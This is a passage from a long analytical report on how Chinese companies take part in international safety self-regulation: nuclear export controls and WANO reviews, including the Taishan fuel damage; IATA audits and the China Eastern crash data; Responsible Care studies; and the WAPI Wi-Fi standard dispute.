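| Specific authorisation | Most transfers of reactor technology to China | Nine months on average in the 2020 financial year |
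| Operational safety | Safety help for an existing civilian reactor under international safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons | The department has to approve in writing within 45 days |
| Radiological emergency | A current or imminent danger to people outside the plant that, in the department's view, nobody can deal with by other means | The company may go ahead if the department doesn't object within 48 hours |

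Foreign experts can also visit American plants under a similar 45-day rule. The Energy Department's guidance gives WANO's benchmarking visits as an example, according to *Energy Department Revises its Part 810 Guidance on Nuclear Export Controls* (Roma, Stenger and colleagues, 2016). The department accepts that foreigners who help to assess an American plant will pick up some technical information, but doesn't consider this a significant risk for the spread of nuclear weapons.

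Nuclear operators benefit from a regulation written by people who expected foreigners to inspect American plants and wanted to allow it. The Commerce Department has no equally broad exemption for companies that want to discuss cyberattacks or other incidents.

CGN benefits less from this than other Chinese operators. Under the Department of Energy's 2018 *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China*, officials by default approve new technology for operational safety at Chinese plants if it passes a technical review and checks on the recipient. For CGN, they by default refuse any transfer until the US government is satisfied with the company's response to a US criminal case, in which prosecutors charged it in 2016 with obtaining nuclear expertise without permission. The department still had the policy on its website in 2026.

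CGN could therefore remain a full member of WANO while American experts had difficulty joining reviews of its plants. An American would probably need the department's written approval to join a team at a CGN reactor, and might not get it. WANO can work around this by sending French, Japanese or Korean engineers instead, but a body made up only of American and Chinese companies couldn't.

Trade in nuclear equipment has been less stable than the exchange of safety advice. In June 2025 the Trump administration reportedly suspended some licences for exports to China, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Comments on U.S. nuclear export controls on China* (2025). WANO, through which nuclear operators share safety advice, continued to develop its Shanghai office.

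### What Framatome asked for at Taishan

A peer review can reveal a problem at a plant, but fixing it may require technical data that belongs to a supplier. The Taishan plant in Guangdong ran into this difficulty in 2021. CGN is its main shareholder and EDF holds 30%. Framatome, which is mostly owned by EDF, designed the plant's two reactors.

Uranium fuel sits in sealed metal rods. If a rod cracks, gases such as xenon escape into the water that cools the reactor. This water circulates in a closed loop, so a few cracked rods need not endanger anyone outside the plant, but the operator has to monitor how much gas builds up and how much the plant releases.

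In late May 2021 Framatome told the US Department of Energy about a potential problem at Taishan's first reactor, according to *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021), a CNN investigation based on leaked documents and carried by WTOP. On 3 June Framatome submitted an "operational safety assistance request". On 8 June it asked for a faster decision and warned of "an imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public". It wanted permission to transfer technical data and any assistance needed to return the plant to normal operation.

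The memo also accused China's nuclear regulator of more than doubling a limit on releases from the plant so that the reactor could keep running. It reported that the reactor had reached 90% of the new limit by 30 May.

Nuclear Engineering International asked why a French company would seek American help with a type of reactor that no American company operated. Framatome most likely needed permission more than help. It has a large American subsidiary, and Part 810 applies to what American engineers know, wherever the reactor is. Roma and colleagues point out that even foreign technology may come under the regulation once somebody has modified it in the United States.

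Part 810 may also explain Framatome's alarming language. The first request matches the 45-day route for operational safety, and the second matches the 48-hour route for emergencies. To use the emergency route, a company has to show a danger to people outside the plant, which the memo's passages on off-site radiation limits described. The emergency route also let Framatome proceed if there was no objection, instead of requiring written approval from a department that refused transfers to CGN by default.

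On 14 June, six days after the memo, Framatome's *Information related to Taishan’s reactor number 1* (2021) called the problem a "performance issue" and stated that the plant was within its safety parameters. This is hard to reconcile with the memo unless Framatome wrote the memo partly to satisfy a legal test, though that does not mean it invented the danger.

It isn't clear whether the department granted the request. When CNN published its report, American officials were still assessing the matter and didn't think the plant was at a "crisis level". That judgement would have weakened the case for the emergency route, and it suggests that the department hadn't simply let the 48 hours run out.

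Two days later, the Chinese authorities estimated that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods were damaged, Nuclear Engineering International reported. They denied relaxing the limits on radiation outside the plant and said the limit they had reviewed was for gas in the cooling water. CGN kept the reactor running for another six weeks, then shut it down to examine the fuel, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Taishan-1 taken off line because of fuel rod damage* (2021). It didn't restart the reactor until August 2022.

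CGN's membership in WANO gave Framatome no special right to send it American technology. Export controls had not affected that membership, but they could still delay the help a member needed when something went wrong.

### Does secrecy protect safety or the operators?

Taishan also shows why critics distrust an industry that examines itself in private. The public learned about the damaged fuel because somebody leaked Framatome's memo, and the Chinese authorities published their estimate of the damage only after CNN's report. CGN or the regulator could have announced the problem at any time, so WANO's confidentiality wasn't the cause. But that confidentiality does prevent people who live near a plant from seeing what WANO's reviewers found there, even though they have an obvious interest in it.

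Secrecy also makes it harder to judge the reviewers. They might go easy on a plant whose staff will one day review theirs, and no outsider could tell. WANO membership didn't prevent the disaster at Tokyo Electric Power Company's Fukushima plant, though the company had belonged for years. WANO responded by reviewing plants more often and more broadly, an admission that its earlier reviews hadn't been enough.

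WANO's leaders reply that the reviews depend on candour. Mitchell argues that the association works best when operators can have "really open, direct, conversations with each other". A shift supervisor might not admit that the night crew ignores an alarm if the remark could end up in a lawsuit. Each country's regulator is responsible for informing the public, and WANO's reviews supplement the regulator's inspections.

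This argument is good where people trust the regulator, but weaker at a plant like Taishan, where the reactor's designer accused the regulator of loosening a limit to keep the plant running.

The International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN body, offers a partial comparison because it publishes many of its safety reviews. One is the *Report of the Operational Safety Review Team (Pre-OSART) Mission to Taishan* (2017). The team spent 18 days at the plant before it opened, compared it with the agency's standards and made recommendations, much as a WANO team would. CGN could evidently accept having some criticism published.

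But staff may have been more guarded with the agency's inspectors than they would be with WANO's. Only WANO and its members could check this, by comparing what the two kinds of review found at the same plant. They could also publish a list of the faults found at each plant without revealing who had mentioned them. That would tell local people much of what they want to know, though managers might then press reviewers to leave faults out.

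## Do Chinese airlines share safety data as well as pass audits?

WANO's reviews are confidential, but IATA, the airlines' trade association, publishes the names of airlines that pass its safety audit. China's largest airlines have to pass it to remain IATA members. Sharing safety data is voluntary, and IATA's published figures don't show how many Chinese airlines do it.

Neither arrangement helped other airlines much when a China Eastern jet crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Chinese government controlled the investigation, and the most detailed public evidence about the cause came from Washington four years later.

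### What the audit checks

IATA launched its Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) in 2003, in cooperation with American, European, Canadian and Australian regulators. IATA has required its members to pass the audit since 2006, according to its Knowledge Hub. The audit covers eight areas, including management, flight operations, maintenance and cargo. A first audit costs an airline about $75,000 plus the auditors' travel, and registration lasts two years, according to ALTA, the association of Latin American airlines.

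Suppose a standard requires an airline to give its pilots enough rest. The auditors check whether the airline's manual includes such a rule, then look at a sample of rosters to see whether schedulers follow it. If the schedulers don't, the auditors record a finding. The airline has to work out why this happened, correct the problem and show evidence of the correction before IATA will register the airline. Auditors also note departures from recommended practices, but the airline doesn't have to correct those.

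Airlines used to hire a private firm for the audit. The *PROS Support Program White Paper* (2024) from ARGUS, one of the four accredited firms, explains that IATA began carrying out a new "risk-based" audit itself in 2023 and planned to use it for all renewals by 2025. Auditors now concentrate on the standards that matter most for a particular airline, and they judge how well its safety systems work as well as whether they exist.

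The 229 risk-based audits of 2025 found twice as many faults on average as conventional audits, although they checked fewer standards, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026). The older audits had probably been missing many faults. Airlines can also no longer choose a lenient audit firm, but the auditor now works for their own trade association.

An airline has commercial reasons to pass IOSA even if it doesn't care about IATA membership. Airlines often sell seats on one another's flights, and each wants to know that its partner is safe. US regulators use IOSA when they decide whether to approve an American airline's foreign partner, and the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) includes it in its guidance on auditing Chinese airlines' foreign partners. The US and Chinese governments therefore both rely on the same private audit, even though they distrust each other's telecoms equipment.

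In May 2026 the registry listed 449 airlines, including 94 that were not IATA members. Air China, China Eastern, China Southern, Hainan Airlines, Xiamen Airlines, Shenzhen Airlines and Sichuan Airlines are IATA members, so they must be registered.

### Does passing make an airline safer?

Registered airlines have far fewer accidents per flight than unregistered ones. The rates below come from IATA (2026), and the accident counts come from IATA's annual safety report (2026). The figures for unregistered airlines and non-members were calculated by subtraction.

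| Airlines in 2025 | Accidents | Accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| On the IOSA registry | 30 | 0.98 |
| Not on the registry | 21 | 2.55 |
| IATA members | 21 | 0.72 |
| Not IATA members | 30 | 3.09 |

IATA adds that the accident rate of registered airlines has been almost three times better since 2005, and that none of them had a fatal accident in 2023. It concludes that the audit improves safety.

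The audit may make airlines safer, but these figures can't prove it. An airline that can afford the audit and expects to pass was probably safer to begin with. Accident rates also vary by region. Africa had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026), compared with 1.32 worldwide. An airline that flies old aircraft to badly equipped airports will tend to have more accidents whether or not anyone audits it.

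IATA's own numbers also suggest that much of the gap in accident rates between registered and unregistered airlines comes from what kind of airline belongs to IATA. Registered airlines outside IATA passed the same audit as its members, but they had nine accidents in 2025, assuming every member that had an accident was registered. The published rates imply that these airlines made only about 1.5 million flights, so they had roughly six accidents per million flights, more than twice the rate of unregistered airlines. This could be bad luck, since the same calculation gives only one accident in 2023 and one in 2024.

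A better test would compare the same airlines before and after their first audit. Even that would be difficult in China, because airlines there became much safer after a series of crashes in the 1990s, while the regulator was also tightening its own rules.

### What airlines put into the shared database

An audit shows what an airline was like when the auditors visited. To find out what goes wrong on ordinary flights, IATA runs a separate set of programmes called Global Aviation Data Management. Two of them matter most here:

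- **Flight Data eXchange** collects the raw measurements that an aircraft records in flight, such as its speed, height and engine settings. By December 2023 it held data from 15 million flights by 7,500 aircraft, according to IATA (2023).
- **Incident Data eXchange** collects reports by staff on safety and security incidents in the air, in the cabin and on the ground (IATA).

Suppose an airline's pilots often approach a mountain airport too fast. The airline can see this in its records, but it can't tell whether its pilots are at fault or the airport is difficult for everyone. If it joins the flight data programme, IATA analyses its recordings by a standard method and merges the results with other airlines' in a database that doesn't identify the airlines. IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)* explains that the airline can then compare itself with the combined figures for similar aircraft or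 the same region. If other airlines' pilots also come in too fast, the airline might ask the airport to change the approach; otherwise, it can retrain its own pilots.

This is free for members, who only have to contribute their data. They are shown combined figures rather than any particular competitor's, which makes it easier for competing airlines to take part. However, combined figures can show that a problem is common without explaining what happened on any one flight. An airline's identity is also hard to hide in a small group. If only two airlines fly a certain aircraft in a region, each can work out the other's results by subtracting its own from the total.

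Airlines that pass the IOSA audit don't have to join the data-sharing programmes. In mid-2026 the programmes had 252 airlines, of which 174 were on the IOSA registry. Those 174 were 39% of all registered airlines, and only 133 of them (30% of all registered airlines) contributed flight data. The other 275 airlines on the registry had passed the audit but shared nothing through these programmes.

### How far do Chinese airlines take part?

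IATA gives no breakdown by country, so Chinese airlines might make up a good part of the 252 or none of it. IATA promoted the programmes to governments in the region in *IATA GADM Safety Data Sharing*, a paper for the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, but that isn't evidence that any airline joined. Chinese airlines also need a foreign database less than most airlines do, because the CAAC runs a national centre that collects their flight recordings. The centre can compare Chinese airlines with one another, but not with foreign airlines such as Lufthansa or Delta.

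Chinese law makes sharing flight data abroad harder but doesn't plainly forbid it. Under the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law of 2021, a company must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", meaning data whose misuse could harm national security or the public interest. Since March 2024, companies have not had to treat data as important unless officials have told them, or announced publicly, that it is. An airline would therefore want to know the CAAC's view before sending any data to IATA.

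A separate law on personal information protects pilots whose names appear in the records. Removing the names satisfies that law but not the rules on important data. An anonymous recording still shows where the aircraft flew, and Chinese airliners share many airports with the air force. These rules leave officials more discretion than the rules on software flaws, which flatly bar researchers from warning most foreigners early.

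Aircraft makers have little part in IATA's safety audits and data sharing. IOSA audits airlines, and the participants IATA counts in its data programmes are airlines and ground handling companies. COMAC, the state-owned maker of China's C919 passenger jet, is neither. Governments decide whether an aircraft's design is safe, so COMAC needs approval from regulators, not from IATA.

Airlines that fly the C919 could still contribute data on it, and COMAC might learn from their findings. But Air China, China Eastern and China Southern fly most C919s, so readers could easily guess the source of the data even if the airlines weren't named. The data would also affect the reputation of a product in which the Chinese government has invested heavily.

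### Who had to explain the China Eastern crash

On 21 March 2022 a China Eastern Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou dived from 29,000 feet into a hillside. China Eastern was an IATA member, so it would have been on the IOSA registry at the time. But the Chinese government, not the airline, was responsible for investigating the crash.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, sets the rules for investigating crashes. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may send representatives. The lead country should produce a preliminary report within 30 days and try to publish a final one within a year, or else publish an update on each anniversary of the crash. Foreign representatives must share what they know with the lead country and may not reveal findings without its consent.

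An airline's duties are much narrower. It has to cooperate with investigators and keep its own operations safe, and IATA can remove it from the registry if it fails the audit. But IATA has no such power over the CAAC. Removing China Eastern because the CAAC hadn't published a report would punish the airline for a decision it didn't make.

### What the American laboratory recovered

The investigators themselves cooperated well. China invited the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to take part, as the convention provides (Global Times), and sent the aircraft's two damaged recorders to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington.

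Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735*, an article on an aviation blog, describes the laboratory's report of 1 July 2022. Four American engineers and six CAAC staff worked on the recorders. They could read five of the six memory chips in the flight data recorder. They also rebuilt a broken connector in the cockpit voice recorder and recovered all four audio channels. The NTSB gave the audio files to the CAAC and kept no copy.

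So the CAAC had the main evidence within about four months of the crash. It has published very little of it:

- **April 2022:** A preliminary report found nothing abnormal about the aircraft, the crew or the weather (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022)).
- **March 2023 and March 2024:** Two anniversary updates gave no cause. They were three and seven paragraphs long, whereas Japan published a 150-page interim statement on a fatal collision in January 2024, as BusinessWorld points out.
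- **March 2025 and March 2026:** The CAAC let two anniversaries pass with no update at all, according to The Star's *Four years after deadly China Eastern plane crash, investigators offer no answers* (2026).

In 2025 the CAAC reportedly refused a citizen's request for an update on a domestic airline crash because of "potential risks to national security and social stability" (AirlineGeeks' *Report on Deadly Crash Withheld Over National Security Concerns*). That account comes from a Hong Kong outlet and a document circulating online, so it isn't certain that the CAAC used those words. If it did, it hasn't publicly explained how the cause of the crash could threaten national security.

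### How the data came out

In May 2022 the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with American officials' early assessment, reported that someone in the cockpit had deliberately put the aircraft into its dive. According to Aviacionline, a Chinese commentator named Qiao replied that only the CAAC had the right to publish findings and that the leak violated the convention. Annex 13 does forbid such disclosures, and at that stage US law did too.

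But the US law bars the NTSB from releasing records of a foreign investigation only until the lead country publishes its final report or two years have passed since the accident, whichever comes first. After that the NTSB "shall release" them (FindLaw). The United States has formally notified other countries that it departs from Annex 13 on this point, which the convention allows.

The NTSB's investigator, Sathya Silva, reminded the CAAC of this in March 2024, the day before the two years were up. Her email appears in *MU5735 Files Released Under FOIA*, an online copy of the correspondence. She warned that journalists would probably soon ask for the flight data, and said she would prefer the CAAC to publish it in a final report. Her Chinese counterpart, Lin Hang, thanked her and asked for a meeting, but no final report followed.

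In January 2026 a Chinese citizen requested the records under the US Freedom of Information Act. The NTSB released nearly 2,000 pages and the flight data at the end of April. They show that the fuel switches for both engines moved to "cutoff" at almost the same moment while the aircraft was cruising, and the engines then slowed. The aircraft dived and made at least one full roll, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The flight data recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, so it didn't capture the rest of the fall. In its analysis, the NTSB found no technical fault that would explain the crash (Chen and Broderick, in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash*).

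A pilot has to pull each of these switches out before moving it, so someone is very unlikely to move one by accident. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, told the Associated Press that the control wheel moved back and forth as if someone was trying to counter the roll. He thought this had "the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit" but wasn't conclusive (San Mateo Daily Journal). Another expert, Tony Stanton, cautioned that the data doesn't prove who moved the switches or why (Regan, *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*). The voice recording might settle this, but only the CAAC has it. The CAAC has previously denied that the crash was intentional, and Chinese censors removed many posts about the American release.

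### Was China unusually secretive?

Late accident reports are common. Fliegerfaust cites an IATA finding that investigators had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents between 2019 and 2023. Governments also have reasonable grounds for caution about a suspected suicide, including concern for the pilots' families and the risk of imitation. American law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit tapes, though it may publish transcripts (NTSB's *Exemptions & Filing a FOIA Appeal*).

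Still, other governments have published similar findings quickly. When Air India 171 crashed in June 2025, India's investigators reported within a month that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff". After a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps in 2015, French investigators published a full report within a year, with recommendations on pilots' mental health. The CAAC could have described the fuel switches without releasing what was said in the cockpit.

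Its silence deprives other airlines of useful information. Pilots often hide mental health problems because they fear losing their medical certificates. If a pilot did cause this crash, other airlines would want to know whether colleagues or doctors had noticed warning signs. The audit can check that an airline has a procedure for pilots who are unfit to fly, and pooled flight data can show how often something unusual happens, but neither can show what went wrong on this flight.

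The American release may also make the next investigation harder. Chinese officials now know that anything they leave with the NTSB can become public after two years, even if they object. They might respond by publishing their own report sooner, or by keeping the recorders in Beijing.

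## Did Responsible Care make chemical companies safer?

IATA can remove an airline from its register for failing an audit. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's worldwide safety and environmental programme, had no outside audits when it began in the United States, and the American association expelled no members in the programme's first decade. American companies that joined didn't cut their toxic pollution faster than companies that stayed out, though they may have had fewer accidents. Hundreds of Chinese companies have signed up since, and their federation still belongs to the global council that coordinates the programme. Nobody seems to have measured whether joining made Chinese plants safer.

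### What a company signs

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical association launched Responsible Care the following year, and the American association adopted it in 1989. Like Chernobyl, Bhopal hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. People who didn't live near a plant didn't distinguish one chemical company from another.

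By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. National associations run the programme and set the detailed rules, and the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) coordinates them. ICCA is a non-profit under Belgian law, although its secretariat uses an American Chemistry Council email address (ICCA 2023). ICCA's *Responsible Care Status Report 2018* counted 62 associations in nearly 70 economies.

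A company's chief executive can also sign the Responsible Care Global Charter, which dates from 2006 and which ICCA revised in 2014. The charter sets no numerical targets, but the company promises to follow the programme wherever it makes or sells chemicals, to keep improving its safety and environmental performance, to press suppliers and customers to do the same, and to publish information about its results.

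The original American codes had the same weakness. They contained more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own goals. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices.

### How the programme reached Chinese companies

Foreign companies brought Responsible Care to China. Their trade body, the Association of International Chemical Manufacturers (AICM), has promoted it since its founding in 1988, according to China Chemical Reporter's *AICM's Responsible Care Concept* (2010). ICCA dates AICM's formal adoption to 1992. By 2018, 40 of AICM's 61 members were taking part, and the programme was compulsory for manufacturers. AICM (2018) reported that 37 members signed or renewed the charter that September. Nearly 30 signed in April 2024, according to China Daily.

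Chinese-owned companies joined Responsible Care through the China Petroleum and Chemical Industry Federation (CPCIF). Its predecessor began promoting the programme in 2002, and 53 companies and chemical parks had made pledges by 2009, according to China Chemical Reporter's *Twelve Chinese Enterprises Release Responsible Care Reports* (2009). BASF's *Promoting Responsible Care in China* instead credits a 2008 visit by Zhang Dejiang, then a vice premier, to the German company's headquarters. The campaign was six years old by then, though the vice premier's support probably helped it.

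The Chinese government also issued the programme's codes, whereas American companies had adopted Responsible Care through an association that wanted to keep the government out of their business. A recommended national industry standard from 2011 set out the codes, which cover emergency response and community awareness, distribution, workers' health, process safety, pollution, and the safe handling of products after sale. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Responsible Care Implementation Guidelines* (2023) replaced that standard in July 2024.

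CPCIF joined ICCA's Responsible Care Leadership Group in 2014, according to Chemistry World's *Government policy drive continues, as self-regulation also grows*. ICCA had good reason to want the federation in the group, since China already produced a third of the world's chemicals, as CHEManager's *Chinese, Global Chemicals Industries Join Forces to Advance Sustainable Development in China* (2014) noted. On 18 September 2015, CPCIF presented its companies' signatures at a ceremony in Shanghai. ICCA's *All Aboard* says more than 300 chief executives signed, while BASF says more than 400 companies did.

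By 2018 CPCIF was reporting 576 participants, including chemical parks. Only 34 of the 576 were on the federation's own list of members. ICCA's report for that year gives a worldwide total of just over 590 charter signatories, 53 of them in Germany, so the Chinese and worldwide figures can hardly be counts of the same thing. China had about 30,000 chemical companies, so about 2% of them took part, presumably the larger ones.

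CPCIF remains on ICCA's *Membership* list and in the ICCA leadership group. A seat in that group doesn't by itself make an association a full ICCA member. When the Gulf states' association got a seat, Zawya (2010) described it as a step towards full membership. Taiwan's association is also in the group, as "Chinese Taipei".

### Who checks the signatories

Because each association writes its own rules, the same logo can stand for very different amounts of scrutiny. ICCA's 2018 report describes these arrangements:

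| Association | Who took part | How it checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | All members | A team that includes someone from the local community visits every three years and publishes its report |
| Austria | 31 of 245 members | Two independent auditors work through about 300 questions every three years |
| AICM (foreign companies in China) | 40 of 61 members | Self-assessment and peer review |
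| CPCIF (Chinese companies) | 576 participants, mostly non-members | No outside check described; some companies report data |

CPCIF also had weaker penalties than most associations. It couldn't expel the 542 participants that weren't members of the federation, so the most it could do was drop them from the programme.

Many associations outside China also relied on trust. The German association depended mainly on self-assessment, and only 12 of the 37 associations that completed ICCA's survey had a procedure for removing companies that failed to improve. ICCA's *More than 30 National Responsible Care Associations Commit to Enhancing Safety* (2024) announces a new platform for collecting verifiable performance data but doesn't name the associations that pledged to use it.

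### Why a weak company might join

Imagine two companies that make solvents. One has spent heavily on preventing leaks and the other hasn't, but people outside the industry can't tell them apart. If both join Responsible Care, both can display the logo. The careless company gains more from this because it is more likely to need a good reputation to protect it after an accident, a problem economists call adverse selection. Joining may also create moral hazard, where the careless company puts even less effort into safety because regulators and campaigners now leave it alone.

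*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds free riding to these problems. Every company benefits if the industry's reputation improves, including those that did nothing to improve it.

A programme that attracts weak companies can still be a good one if they improve after joining, and they have the most to learn. The American association held thousands of meetings a year, where companies could pick up better methods and the head of a lagging company might be embarrassed in front of other chief executives.

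King and Lenox argue that companies may need the threat of penalties from "informed outsiders". If a careless company knows that an honest auditor will find its leaks and that it loses the logo if it fails the audit, it has to fix the leaks or stay out of the program. Competitors can't easily impose such penalties, partly because competition law limits how far they can punish one another. A board member of the American association described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

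### What happened to pollution

King and Lenox could test the American programme because US law requires plants to report their toxic emissions. They compared 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

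Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies outside it, as adverse selection predicts, and they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The evidence is too weak to show that membership slowed improvement, so the safest reading is that it didn't speed it up.

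Even that might be too harsh on the programme. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 it was the non-members that began cutting theirs faster. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn critics' attention to companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing members with non-members would count some of the programme's benefit against it.

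In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining Responsible Care from differences between the companies that join and those that don't. Their method relies on the fact that a company joins as a whole, while its pollution comes from individual plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme. Since the pressure in New Jersey has no direct effect on Louisiana, any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution should come from the programme.

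This method works only if Dow doesn't copy its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks on that assumption, but it remains the method's weakest point because companies do copy what works.

They studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside Responsible Care. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the increase was equal to nearly four years of the average decline. The draft, which used a smaller sample, found an increase in only some versions of the analysis and no average reduction in any. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but both versions support King and Lenox's finding that membership didn't reduce pollution.

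### Accidents, and the effect of outside certification

The record on accidents is better. Estimates for 2,963 American plants over the same years suggest that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69%. Matching members' plants with similar ones outside the programme gives a benefit of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Because the two estimates differ so much, the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Even the smaller figure implies savings of $180 million a year.

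Publicity may explain why the programme succeeded on accidents but failed on pollution. An explosion puts a company's name in the news, while its routine emissions go into a government database that few people read. A company that joined to protect its reputation would therefore have much more reason to prevent explosions than to cut routine emissions.

By the early 2000s the American association was responding to its critics. Terry Yosie, who ran the programme there, told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 the association required outside certification under Responsible Care itself. King later wrote that effective programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and cited a government report that credited his research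 with helping Responsible Care to "achieve its promise" (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

Two later studies give that claim little support. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) looked at 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant change in how often accidents happened or how serious they were.

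These results count against the idea that bringing in an outside auditor is enough. An auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing its emissions without requiring it to emit less. The certifiers also lacked the kind of regulatory backing that INPO's nuclear inspections have. Certification may still have helped, because serious accidents are rare and a modest improvement is hard to detect. If membership had already prevented many accidents before 2005, there were also fewer left for certification to prevent.

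### Tianjin, Xiangshui and the Chinese record

No comparable estimate seems to exist for China. In 2009 China Chemical Reporter found that Chinese companies' Responsible Care reports lagged behind those of multinationals, most obviously in the amount of data they disclosed. One fertiliser plant claimed to have cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 6,400 tons a year, but a company's own figure for one gas is little evidence of plant safety.

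At BASF's plants in Germany, by contrast, deaths in incidents fell from more than 20 a year in the 1970s to zero after 2000. But the German industry adopted Responsible Care only in 1991, so the programme can't explain the whole improvement. The programme's practical benefits are easier to see in China, where BASF shared its safety methods with other companies in a Shanghai industrial zone. Officials from the city also visited BASF's fire brigade in Germany to study emergency response.

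Two disasters show how much remained to be done. On 12 August 2015 chemicals exploded at a Ruihai International Logistics warehouse in the port of Tianjin, leaving 173 people dead or missing. On 21 March 2019 an explosion at Tianjiayi Chemical in Xiangshui, Jiangsu province, killed 78. Chemical waste that the company had stored illegally for years had caught fire by itself.

Neither company is known to have signed the Global Charter, but that doesn't prove they stayed out of the programme. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Charter* (2021) lists more than 580 signatories, but it dates from after both accidents and might omit a company that had signed and then closed. Ruihai could hardly have taken part in the Shanghai ceremony, which was held five weeks after its warehouse exploded. It also stored chemicals rather than making them, so it was a marginal candidate for a manufacturers' programme.

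If neither company was a member, the disasters show the limits of a voluntary programme that reached about one Chinese chemical company in fifty, but not how well Responsible Care works for its members. Chemistry World reported that several Chinese companies joined or applied to join after recent accidents. Some probably wanted to learn and some may have wanted the logo, but nobody can tell which without outside checks.

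CPCIF kept its place in ICCA's leadership group after both explosions. ICCA had no obvious reason to remove a national federation over accidents at two companies, so CPCIF's continued membership is no evidence of how safe Chinese plants are. ICCA asks for codes, workshops and some performance data, and a federation can supply all of these while many of the factories in its industry remain dangerous.

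The Chinese government relied on compulsion instead. In 2017 it ordered hazardous chemical plants to move out of densely populated areas or convert to safer production, with deadlines running to 2025. In 2018 it created a Ministry of Emergency Management, which took over work safety supervision. After the Xiangshui explosion, local authorities decided to close the chemical park where it happened, and Jiangsu began closing many other chemical plants. Legal changes in 2021 raised the maximum fine for the worst accidents to 100 million yuan (roughly $15 million) and let prosecutors charge people over certain grave dangers before anyone had been hurt.

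State supervision and outside assessment also existed before the disasters. National inspectors listed 13 hazards at Tianjiayi about a year before it exploded. Investigators also found that consultancies had produced false safety assessments in both cases, and Chinese courts convicted staff of the firm that had vouched for Ruihai's warehouse. An outside audit can't discourage a careless company from joining just to use the logo if the company can buy the result.

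## Why does China found international technology bodies of its own?

Chinese companies could join every body described so far, but on terms that foreigners had largely set. China has also founded international bodies of its own, for internet policy, power grids, short-range wireless and AI. The motives vary. SparkLink, a wireless alliance linked to Huawei, seems partly intended as a safeguard against exclusion. The World AI Cooperation Organization gives the Chinese government more influence over AI rules and offers poorer countries something they want. So far, Chinese companies have joined the new bodies without leaving the old ones.

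### WAPI, the Wi-Fi standard that China tried to impose

In 2003 the Chinese government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to use WAPI, a Chinese security standard for how a laptop and a router prove their identity to each other and encrypt what they send. China had reason to want a new security standard, because researchers had shown in 2001 how to break Wi-Fi's original encryption, and the IEEE didn't approve a full replacement, 802.11i, until June 2004.

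The Chinese government disclosed WAPI's encryption method only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo), according to ANSI. A foreign company that wanted to sell Wi-Fi products in China had to work with one of 24 Chinese companies, many of them potential competitors. *China's WAPI Policy* (Cromer, 2005) found it unclear whether WAPI was any more secure than Wi-Fi. Outsiders could hardly check this while the encryption method was secret.

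Intel responded in March 2004 by saying it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China after May (Griffith, 2004, *Intel Tells China*). The US trade representative, Robert Zoellick, hinted at a World Trade Organization case (RCR Wireless News, *Intel, Bush administration get tougher on China*). The Chinese government had already moved its deadline from December 2003 to June 2004. On 21 April, after a day of trade talks in Washington, it postponed the WAPI requirement indefinitely and promised to work WAPI into international standards instead (The Register, 2004).

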